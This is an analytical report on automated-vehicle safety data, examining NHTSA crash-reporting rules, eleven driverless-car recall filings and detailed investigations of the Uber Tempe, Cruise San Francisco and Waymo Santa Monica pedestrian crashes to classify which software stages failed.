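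Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* also criticizes the rule that a company has to report a crash only after receiving notice of it. In its example, Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise driver-assistance system from a social media post two weeks later, and of another when federal investigators contacted the company after a month. Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to identify crashes whenever they have the technical means. Operators of driverless taxis monitor their cars more closely, but a car that fails to detect a thin cable might also fail to register brushing against it.

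The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles, argued that the order imposes a growing burden without a proven safety benefit. It wanted NHTSA to stop requiring reports on Level 2 systems and ADS crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. It also said that repairing a modern vehicle's sensors after a small bump could easily cost more than that. This is a fair objection to measuring severity by repair cost. But the alliance's proposal would remove many of the reports most useful for research on rare objects, because a light collision with a chain can reveal the same recognition failure as a serious one.

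None of these three organizations asked for a field for the part of the ADS that failed, so researchers would still have had to infer causes from the narratives even if NHTSA had accepted all their proposals for better data. Marsh, the chief executive of Robo Shepherd, separately proposed standardized definitions, categories and metrics in *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*.

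NHTSA replied in May 2026 that it would leave the order unchanged for now. It kept the 30-second rule because a shorter period could miss confusion during a handover and make new data harder to compare with old. It rejected independent verification of the reports, saying this would delay them and add to companies' work. It said it would keep reviewing which redacted information it could release.

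The order runs for three years from April 24, 2025, but NHTSA also needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect the reports. In its first notice of 2026, NHTSA requested an extension of a current approval. By May, it was requesting the "reinstatement" of a previous one, which suggests the approval had lapsed. It is unclear whether OMB has since granted the request. Jang's data includes reports through August 2026, so companies were still filing that summer.

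NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. When the order was still due to expire in April 2026, Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* reported that the agency would propose the rule within the year. In May 2026, NHTSA still described the rule as planned. In July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for national data-sharing on automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), published in November, does not list a proposed crash-reporting rule among the agency's actions.

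## Causes stated in recall filings

Recall filings are among the few public documents in which a developer explains what went wrong in its own software. An ADS recall seldom takes cars off the road. Waymo, for example, owns all the cars it recalls and has usually updated them before it files. Waymo (2024) described one recall as a way to tell the public about an update it had begun installing two months earlier.

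In six recall filings submitted to NHTSA between February 2024 and July 2026, Waymo either left the "Description of the Cause" field blank or entered "NR", meaning "not reported". Any explanation appears in the description of the defect, the chronology or the remedy. NHTSA's own labels add little, since NHTSA used "autonomous/self driving: software" both for the wrong prediction of a towed pickup's motion and for cars that drove into construction zones.

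### Eleven ADS recalls

The last column of the table shows which of four cases fits best: a missed rare object, a misclassified rare object, an ordinary object missed in ordinary conditions, or an unusual situation made up of ordinary objects.

| Recall | Vehicles | Triggering events or conditions | Cause given | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, after an October 2021 crash | 3 | Test car hit a center divider and a traffic sign | Rounding error led the ADS to shut down | None |
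| Waymo, February 2024 | 444 | 2 collisions with the same towed pickup | Wrong prediction of the pickup's motion | Rare form of object, or unusual situation |
| Waymo, June 2024 | 672 | 1 collision with a utility pole | Low "damage score" and no hard road edge on the map | None (object detected) |
| Cruise, by August 2024 | Not given | Inappropriate hard braking, with several rear-end collisions | "Miscalculations" | Unclear |
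| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers | How the ADS detected the object or responded to it | Rare object, missed or misclassified |
| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | 13 known events at stopped school buses, 12 with citations | New prediction method made cars conclude that they were in the way | Unusual situation |
| Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 car drove into a flooded road | Car detected the water and slowed but did not stop | None (hazard detected) |
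| Waymo, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries into freeway construction zones | Wrong priority for other hazards "and/or" failure to recognize the zone | Unusual situation |
| Zoox, 2026 | 105 | Heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes | Software may not detect and respond to the smoke | Missed rare object, loosely |
| Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 entries into closed freeway lanes | Cars did not correctly identify the closures | Unusual situation |
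| Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision where police were directing traffic | ADS did not retain an officer's command to stop | Unusual situation |

The Pony.ai and Cruise entries come from the California State Assembly paper. For the November recalls, the event counts come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and the causes come from Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper account of the filings. The list is incomplete and omits other Cruise and Zoox recalls, including the one Cruise made after its car dragged a pedestrian in an October 2023 crash.

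Pony.ai's recall shows that the object a car hits can be misleading about the cause of the crash. Computers store many decimal numbers only approximately, so two calculations of the same quantity can differ in the last digits. According to a policy report quoted by the California State Assembly, one of Pony.ai's diagnostic functions could wrongly treat such a harmless difference as a mismatch in the car's location. The ADS shut down, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds. A crash database would list this as a collision with a fixed object, but nothing suggests that the software had trouble recognizing the divider or the sign.

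Cruise's recall is harder to classify because the Assembly paper does not specify what the cars miscalculated. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2023 after complaints that Cruise's cars braked hard without good reason and that other vehicles had hit them from behind. It closed the case in August 2024, after a recall to fix the miscalculations. The recall would belong in the broad share of failures, which includes misclassified ordinary objects, if the cars had braked because they misclassified harmless objects as dangerous, but not if they had wrongly predicted that other drivers would cut in.

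### A detected vehicle with a wrongly predicted path

In the two Phoenix collisions with a towed pickup, the tow truck was driving straight in a shared center turn lane. The pickup faced backwards and its rearmost wheels were turned to one side, so it stuck out at a constant angle into the travel lane on the right. The first Waymo car approached from behind in that lane.

The ADS must have detected the pickup, because Waymo says the system predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly. Waymo did not describe the predicted path. Perhaps the software predicted that the pickup would swing into line behind the tow truck and leave the lane, as most towed vehicles would. The car continued, and its front left corner hit the pickup at a low relative speed.

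It is debatable whether better recognition would have prevented these collisions. If the software had a class for vehicles being towed at an angle, the right label might have led to the right prediction. Without such a class, "pickup" was a correct label, but it didn't indicate that the pickup was being towed at an angle. An analyst who counts that omission as a recognition failure would attribute this recall to rare objects, while one who follows Waymo's wording would attribute it to prediction.

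### Detected hazards that the car treated as passable

Waymo's collision with a utility pole began with an error in the perception stage, which gave the pole a low "damage score". This score presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do, so a pole should get a high score, unlike a paper bag.

As a second layer of protection, Waymo's maps are supposed to put a hard road edge between a pole and the drivable surface. That edge was missing in this Phoenix alley, so neither the score nor the map led the car to avoid the pole. Waymo changed the software's response to poles and updated its maps to meet its own specifications, which suggests that the old map of the alley did not meet them.

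This recall fits none of the four cases. A pole is an ordinary object, and the software must have detected it to give it a score. The error could still count as a recognition failure if recognizing an object includes judging its hardness.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio.

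Waymo limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", so the speed of the road probably affected the decision. The software may have compared the danger of stopping in fast traffic with the danger of the water, although Waymo does not give a reason. As an interim remedy, the company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This would help equally well whether the software misjudged the water's depth or chose the wrong response to it, so the remedy doesn't show which fault caused the defect. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed.

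Some of the 16 collisions with chains and gates may also have involved barriers that the car detected but misjudged. Waymo attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to the car's response to the detection, both of which assume that the car detected something. It could have detected a chain too late to stop, which would count as a missed object, or mistaken a few lidar points for harmless clutter, which would count as a misclassified one.

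### Scenes whose rules the car did not follow

A stopped school bus is an ordinary vehicle with an unusual rule attached: while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out, other drivers must wait. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the fullest causal explanation in any of the company's filings. The failure developed in five steps:

1. A Waymo car detected the bus and stopped, or began to stop.
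2. A separate feature, designed to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles such as public and school buses, remained active.
3. Software released on August 20, 2025 used a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do.
4. With the new predictions, the ADS sometimes concluded that it was obstructing the school bus or another priority vehicle.
5. The car drove on to get out of the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm extended.

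The feature in step 2 did not cause this behavior until the new prediction method was introduced. Waymo's remedy changed the car's priorities so that remaining stopped for a school bus takes precedence over getting out of another vehicle's way. An analyst could attribute the defect to prediction, which had changed, or to planning, which Waymo repaired, but the cars recognized the buses well enough to stop for them.

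After its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced new operating measures. A month later, cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The filing does not specify whether the software ranked other freeway hazards too high, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

Either cause could produce the same movement. A car may drive through a gap between two cones because it does not recognize the line of cones as a closure. It may also recognize the closure but enter anyway because its planner ranks another hazard as more urgent. Waymo does not identify the other hazards, but a fast vehicle behind the car is a hypothetical example.

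Waymo's description of the remedy is slightly more informative than its description of the cause. In its first filing, in June 2026, Waymo promised "software improvements" to avoid entering construction zones and to detect when a car was inside one. It amended the filing in July to list better recognition of the zones, a higher priority for them over other hazards, and lower speeds when the car detects that it may be in one. Waymo apparently thought both recognition and planning could be improved, but it kept the "and/or" in its description of the defect. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* attributed the incidents only to failures to recognize closures and zones. A tally based on news coverage would therefore overstate what Waymo had concluded about recognition.

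In the recall over manual traffic control, Tiền Phong reports that the ADS did not adequately retain an officer's command to stop while the officer was out of sight. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer directing traffic on May 8, 2026 signaled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. Once the intersection looked clear, the car drove forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo linked no other collisions to this defect, according to Tiền Phong.

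Platform Aeronaut reproduces a federal crash report that probably describes the same event, although the day is redacted. In the report, a Waymo car in Austin stopped at an intersection where police were directing traffic, then proceeded after cross traffic cleared. A passenger car entered the intersection at an officer's direction, and the two cars collided while the Waymo was moving at 8 mph. The narrative does not mention that the Waymo lost sight of an officer. Someone classifying the crash from this narrative alone could reasonably assume that the Waymo had never understood the officer's signal, which the recall filing rules out if both accounts describe the same crash.

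### The count by case and component

Two of the eleven recalls (18%), one involving chains and gates and the other heavy smoke, fit the category of missed or misclassified rare objects. Four fit that of unusual road situations, and the towed pickup recall could fit either. The other four fit no category or are unclear. None of the eleven clearly involves an ordinary object missed in ordinary conditions, though such failures may still happen. The best public candidates, Avride's collisions with a dumpster and a truck door, appear in an NHTSA investigation rather than a recall filing.

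The share could be lower or higher than 18%, and with only eleven recalls, each disputed classification changes it by nine percentage points. If the cars recognized all the barriers and the smoke but responded badly, the share would be zero. Counting the towed pickup as a rare object that the software did not properly recognize would raise it to 27%. Under the broad definition, the pole and Cruise's braking could also count, raising it to 45%.

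The components are even harder to separate:

| Component implicated | Recalls | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | 1 | Pony.ai's rounding error |
| Prediction | 1 | Towed pickup |
| Planning | 1 | Flooded roads |
| Prediction and planning | 1 | School buses |
| Perception and mapping | 1 | Utility pole |
| Perception, planning or both | 5 | Chains and gates, heavy smoke, construction zones, closed lanes, manual traffic control |
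| Not specified | 1 | Cruise's hard braking |

Perception may have contributed to six of the eleven recalls, but none can be confidently attributed to perception alone. For manual traffic control, whether perception is at fault depends on the system's design, since either perception or planning could be responsible for remembering an officer's command once the officer is hidden from view. Counting only recalls with a single faulty stage, as some simulation studies do with collisions, would leave three, none with the fault in perception. That result would look precise only because it excluded the other eight recalls.

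### Defects, events and collisions

A recall covers all the events a company traces to one defect. The pole recall covers one collision and the chains and gates recall covers 16, but each counts once in the table of recalls. Counting recalls can therefore give a different result from counting events, as Waymo's eight recalls show. In the table below, "unusual situations" are those involving school buses, construction zones, closed lanes and manual traffic control.

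| What one counts | Total | Chains and gates | Unusual situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 8 | 1 (13%) | 4 (50%) |
| Events mentioned | 58 | 16 (28%) | 38 (66%) |
| Collisions mentioned | 20 | 16 (80%) | 1 (5%) |
| Vehicles recalled | 22,033 | 1,212 (6%) | 15,914 (72%) |

Chains and gates account for between 6% and 80% of the total, depending on the unit. The 80% is their share of the collisions Waymo mentioned in these eight recalls. It does not show that failures to recognize chains and gates caused most of Waymo's collisions overall. Other failures, such as entering a closed lane, may not result in a collision.

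The vehicle total is the least useful of the four. Each Waymo recall covers nearly every car running the affected software, and the company estimates that 100% of those cars have the defect, so the total mainly reflects the size of the fleet at the time. The same car can also appear in several recalls. Weighting recalls by vehicle count makes a 2026 defect look much more important than a 2024 defect simply because Waymo has grown.

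The count of 58 events is a minimum. Waymo based its second set of freeway restrictions on the Bay Area incidents "and other events", which it did not describe. A manufacturer has to show in its filing that a defect exists, but it does not have to list every event the defect caused.

Companies and regulators also choose which faults become recalls. Waymo had identified collisions with chains and gates as an area for improvement, and was already updating its software, when NHTSA began asking about them in May 2024. Waymo finished installing the fix that December and decided on a recall in May 2025. Without NHTSA's investigation, Waymo might have fixed the defect in a routine update without describing it publicly, as companies probably have with other faults.

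The towed pickup recall came about in a similar way. Waymo considered the collisions minor and the circumstances exceptionally rare, but it discussed them with NHTSA on five dates before deciding to file. NHTSA opened the school bus investigation after a media report of a Waymo car passing in front of a stopped bus. A mistake near schoolchildren is more likely to be filmed, reported and investigated than running over a strip of tire. Debris caused more impacts than chains, cables and ropes in NHTSA's crash data, yet none of the eleven recalls concerns debris.

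The subjects of Waymo's recalls have also changed. The three recalls through May 2025 all involved collisions with physical objects, while the five since then involve school buses, floodwater, closed roads and police directions. Better object recognition could explain part of the change, but so could more freeway driving, a larger fleet and regulators paying more attention to traffic violations, and eight recalls are too few to distinguish among these explanations.

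### Failures that continued after the remedy

In two of Waymo's recalls, failures of the same kind continued after the remedy, which suggests that the stated cause was incomplete or the repair did not work.

Waymo finished installing its school bus update on November 17, 2025. Almost a year later, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying it aims to "identify the causes" of those later reports.

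Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it and issues one, and schools close for part of the period between March and November. Waymo's reply also implies that citations continued for some time after the update.

The stated cause may therefore have been incomplete. Waymo's explanation covers cars that slowed or stopped and then drove on because the software determined that they were in the way. The update might not have fixed that behavior in every case, or a different fault might have produced similar violations. For example, a failure to detect the stop arm would be a recognition failure, unlike the one Waymo described, and would need a different repair. The table counts one school bus defect, but NHTSA may find several.

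The Straits Times also reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and that schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In its filing, Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect. Local records can contain incidents that a recall filing leaves out. The difference does not prove that other faults were involved, because not every violation leads to a citation and the counts may cover different periods.

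The freeway problem returned more quickly. Waymo had updated its freeway-capable cars by June 29, 2026. Between October 1 and November 6, its cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. Cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles marked these closures, according to Tiền Phong. Waymo narrowed its freeway operations on November 6, but three more cars entered a marked construction zone on November 9. It added restrictions over the next two days.

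California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. In a statement that Rivers quotes, the state's DMV cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Engadget reports that three of the incidents were in Burlingame, and that another car tried to get around a highway patrol vehicle that was deliberately holding back the traffic behind it. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

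An ADS could detect and correctly classify every vehicle in a traffic break and still fail to infer that it must not pass. A patrol car in a lane often has no special meaning, unlike a line of cones, which has a standard one. Better cone recognition would probably not prevent this kind of failure, so the June remedy could have worked as intended without resolving it.

Waymo responded to the ban by suspending freeway trips across the United States. The company said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries and claimed that its cars outperform comparable human drivers, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A spokesperson told Engadget that the November recalls were "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach".

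The absence of collisions is relevant to judging harm but less relevant to finding causes, because a car that enters a closed lane has failed whether or not a worker is there. Waymo had finished updating its cars for manual traffic control before it filed the recall for that problem. It was still working on a remedy for closed lanes at the end of November, and its cars stayed off freeways in the meantime.

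## Crashes and defects investigated in depth

A crash report or recall filing usually gives a sentence or two about the cause. Investigators with access to a vehicle's logs can reconstruct what its software detected, predicted and planned, sometimes to within a tenth of a second. Two ADS crashes have unusually detailed public accounts of this kind. An Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and a Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. In both crashes, correcting any one of several errors might have changed the outcome.

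Much less is known about a third crash, in which a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot covers hundreds of crashes, but Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so a human driver was responsible for watching the road in all of them.

### How the cases were selected

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, examined the Tempe crash and is examining the one in Santa Monica. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyze its own crash during the regulatory crisis that followed. These crashes received so much attention because a person was killed or hurt, or the victim was a child near a school, while minor collisions, such as a car scraping a chain, do not get such detailed analysis.

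The investigated crashes differ greatly from typical ones. All three ADS cases involve pedestrians, although NHTSA's crash data contains far more impacts with debris and chains than with pedestrians. Even if three crashes were a random sample and none involved a rare object, the true share of crashes involving rare objects could be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. The cases help show how failures develop inside an ADS, but they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of failure is.

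### Tempe: a pedestrian with a changing label

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's developmental ADS was driving at about 45 mph on a dry road with street lighting. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The SUV hit her at 39 mph and killed her. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline from the car's logs, condensed here:

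| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the pedestrian | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
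| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Detects an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The car had also begun slowing slightly for a planned right turn, which had nothing to do with the pedestrian.

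Radar first detected the pedestrian when she was about 350 feet away, but each time Uber's software changed her class, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. This was a problem because the software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally have the goal of following that lane.

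Without those positions, the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept her in the same class long enough to build up a short history, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the SUV. Neither prediction had her crossing in front of the SUV. The prediction that finally revealed the danger may not have had her crossing either, because by then she was in the SUV's lane and the software had again classified her as a bicycle, which it would have predicted to follow that lane.

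Continuously classifying the pedestrian as a pedestrian would have helped. The software did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, but with a continuous classification it could still predict that they would cross, based on their observed speed and direction. The NTSB is not entirely clear about why this never happened in this crash. It attributes the missing pedestrian class in one passage to the lack of a crosswalk and a design that ignored jaywalking. In another, it describes the system as able to identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but unable to assign them the goal of crossing.

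### The rules that delayed braking

Uber's braking rules defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. Once the ADS detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had introduced this delay because it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. The human operator was supposed to step in, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began.

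After the delay, the ADS would brake at up to its limit only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe. The delay took up one of the last 1.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

Based on the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 22 meters from the point of impact with 1.2 seconds left and would have needed to brake at about 8.4 m/s² to stop in time. Police estimated that it could average about 9 m/s² on that road, but Uber limited braking to 7 m/s². The limit on how quickly braking could increase was even more restrictive, because reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds. Removing only the one-second delay would therefore have reduced the speed at impact but probably not prevented the collision.

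A correct prediction slightly earlier would have let the SUV stop in time. When the software briefly classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, 2.5 seconds before impact, the SUV was about 48 meters away. Braking within both of Uber's limits would have stopped it in roughly 42 meters.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its ADS was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking started 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only slightly before Uber's software had detected an emergency. The SUV avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to cross, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. But Thatcham Research,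 a British vehicle-testing organization, replicated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### A rare object, a wrong prediction or a planning rule?

The Tempe crash passes the causal test for several stages at once:

| Change | Likely result | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Classify her as a pedestrian throughout | The ADS might have predicted her crossing in time to stop | Perception |
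| Keep her earlier positions when her class changes | The ADS might have predicted her crossing despite the wrong class | Prediction |
| Brake fully as soon as the emergency is detected | A slower impact, and perhaps no impact if she had time to get clear | Planning |
| Leave Volvo's emergency braking on | No collision in 17 of 20 simulated variations | Backup system |
| Have an operator who is watching the road | Probably no collision, or a slower one | Human supervision |

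Uber also simulated the crash with repaired software from September 2018. This version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. It kept an object's history when its classification changed, and it accounted for jaywalking. Because Uber changed several things at once, the simulation shows that the new software would have worked but not which change was necessary. Correcting one message at a time, as Wan and colleagues did, would be more informative.

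The pedestrian is hard to describe as a rare object. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported occasionally encountering people crossing outside crosswalks. In June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in a day along that stretch of road, though a musical event nearby probably raised the numbers. People pushing bicycles are less common than people just walking, so an analyst could call her a rare form of pedestrian. Otherwise, the crash counts only toward the broad share, because the system misclassified an ordinary object.

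The NTSB instead determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her. She had been streaming a television show and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the impact. The SUV left a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and according to the NTSB, an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety-risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

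This is a reasonable conclusion for an agency trying to prevent similar accidents, since everyone expected a developmental ADS to make mistakes and the operator was there to catch them. But in a database that recorded only the probable cause, one of the best-documented ADS failures would appear as human error, with no mention of the software.

In the 18 months or so before the crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 other, less serious crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Other vehicles hit the test vehicles in 33 of them, and a passing pedestrian vandalized a stopped test car in two more. In one of the remaining two, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. In the other, the test car struck a bent bollard that stuck out from the bicycle lane. The bollard is a good candidate for a rare form of an ordinary object, but the report's only sentence about it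 does not show whether the software had detected it.

### San Francisco: the first impact

On October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who had walked into a San Francisco intersection against the signal and paused in its lane. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of Exponent's analysis of the crash as part of a law firm's longer investigation.

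Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both. The paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only whether either would conflict with the Cruise car's own path. It did not account for a possible collision between them, or for where the pedestrian might end up afterward.

The Nissan struck the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Within a second of the Nissan's impact, as it carried her along, the Cruise car was classifying and tracking her only intermittently. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The software was now detecting an unknown object that it could not track accurately, but it eventually registered that the space ahead was occupied. The car began to brake and steer right a quarter of a second before impact, slowing only from 19.1 to 18.6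 mph.

Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her. The conclusion about human drivers is fairly convincing because Exponent used reaction times of two to three seconds for an unexpected hazard at night, plus more than a second for braking.

Exponent's conclusion about the ADS is less convincing. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided contact if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. The Nissan had hit the pedestrian more than two seconds before that deadline, and an ADS does not need as long as a human to react. Braking immediately in response to the collision in the next lane would therefore probably have prevented the car's first impact with her. Exponent does list the car's failure to anticipate that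 she might enter its lane as a contributing factor.

This part of the crash seems closest to a failure by the ADS to anticipate an unusual road situation. Better recognition might also have helped, since the car lost reliable track of the pedestrian before she reached its lane. But it had recognized her correctly a few seconds earlier, when it could already have responded more cautiously.

### San Francisco: the drive after the impact

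The second failure began when the collision-detection software misidentified where the car had been hit. After any collision, the software determined this from the most recent tracking information. Just before the impact, the pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that the relevant lidar sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car.

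The car therefore treated the collision as a less serious side impact. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it was supposed to pull over in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the car moved forward to look for an acceptable place to stop, reaching 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath.

The car's software never registered that the car was dragging someone. It briefly detected her legs, which were visible to one camera throughout, but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because its left rear wheel was rotating differently from the others, which the software interpreted as a malfunction requiring an immediate stop. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after the first contact. Exponent points out that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have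 driven on without investigating.

Exponent called the mistaken side impact the root cause of this movement and the map error a contributing factor. That ranking is somewhat arbitrary because, on Exponent's account, the car would apparently have stayed where it was if either the collision location or the map had been correct. The event could count as a perception failure or a mapping failure, as could Waymo's later collision with a utility pole.

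Exponent ruled out the intermittent classification of the pedestrian as a contributor to the drive after the impact, because Cruise's collision software treated every object other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a pedestrian. The dragging resulted instead from an error in her position. Someone who coded this crash as an "unrecognized object" would have identified a real recognition error but wrongly attributed the dragging to it. The crash could still count as a failure involving a rare object if a person lying against the bumper is a rare form of pedestrian and perception includes locating her correctly.

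The company's shorter accounts are less useful for deciding this. In its recall filing, Cruise (2023) wrote that its collision-detection subsystem could make a car pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". This is accurate but incomplete. An earlier statement, which Cruise's communications staff drafted for reporters less than three hours after the crash, wrongly claimed that the car had stopped completely right after hitting the pedestrian. The staff did not yet know about the dragging, which an engineer described to colleagues at 3:45 that morning. A researcher who had only that statement would have had no reason to look for a second failure.

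### Who investigates, and how far back

Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise and could not guarantee that they were complete. The published version of its analysis has whole pages blacked out, including most of the detailed discussion of what the car perceived. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) criticized the heavy redaction and described Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. The findings are unflattering to Cruise, but outsiders cannot check how Exponent distinguished root causes from contributing factors.

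The scope of an investigation also affects which causes it finds. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the Cruise crash from the law firm's and Exponent's reports and noted that both excluded safety engineering and operational safety practices. The NTSB examined those matters at Uber, including operator training, phone policies and the decision to replace two operators per car with one. It identified a distracted operator and a poor safety culture as causes of the Tempe crash, while Exponent found that Cruise's software had mislocated the impact. Had each investigated the other's case, the official root cause might have been a software error for Tempe and a management decision for Cruise.

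NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise after two reports of crashes involving pedestrians, and it also identified two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks. The recall that followed the October crash addressed how the cars behaved after a collision, so it would not have explained why they came too close to people.

### Santa Monica: what is established so far

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a 9-year-old student who was crossing a street in a school zone, away from an intersection. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the elementary school and turned left onto that street, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (March 2026).

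NHTSA (2026) opened its own investigation and noted that the crash happened during normal drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) quotes a blog post in which Waymo said the child "suddenly entered the roadway from behind a double-parked SUV". Waymo also said that the car braked hard from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that the child's injuries were minor.

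If this is right, the crash did not involve a rare or unrecognized object. A child is an ordinary road user, and an automated driving system cannot recognize one who is hidden from its sensors. The car's speed before the child appeared would then matter more. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so braking that slows a car from 17 to 6 mph would bring it to a stop over the same distance from about 16 mph (√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9). On Waymo's figures, approaching about 1 mph slower and braking at the same place with the same force would have prevented the collision.

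The calculation is a reason to investigate the planning stage even if perception worked as well as it could, because a planner that accounted for the children and double-parked cars might have set a lower speed. It does not prove that 17 mph was negligent, since any speed looks slightly too high after a collision that a car almost avoided.

The logs could also undermine Waymo's explanation. If the car had detected part of the child above, below or beside the SUV, or had tracked her before she went behind it, investigators would have to explain why it did not predict that she would emerge. A delay between when she came into view and when the car began braking could point to late detection or a slow response. Neither agency appears to have published a finding on these points, so the crash can't yet be assigned to any of the stages.

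### Autopilot: ordinary vehicles and a responsible driver

NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes, and closed it in April 2024. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so its crashes do not count as ADS failures, but they provide a much larger set of cases in which a partially automated car hit something in its path.

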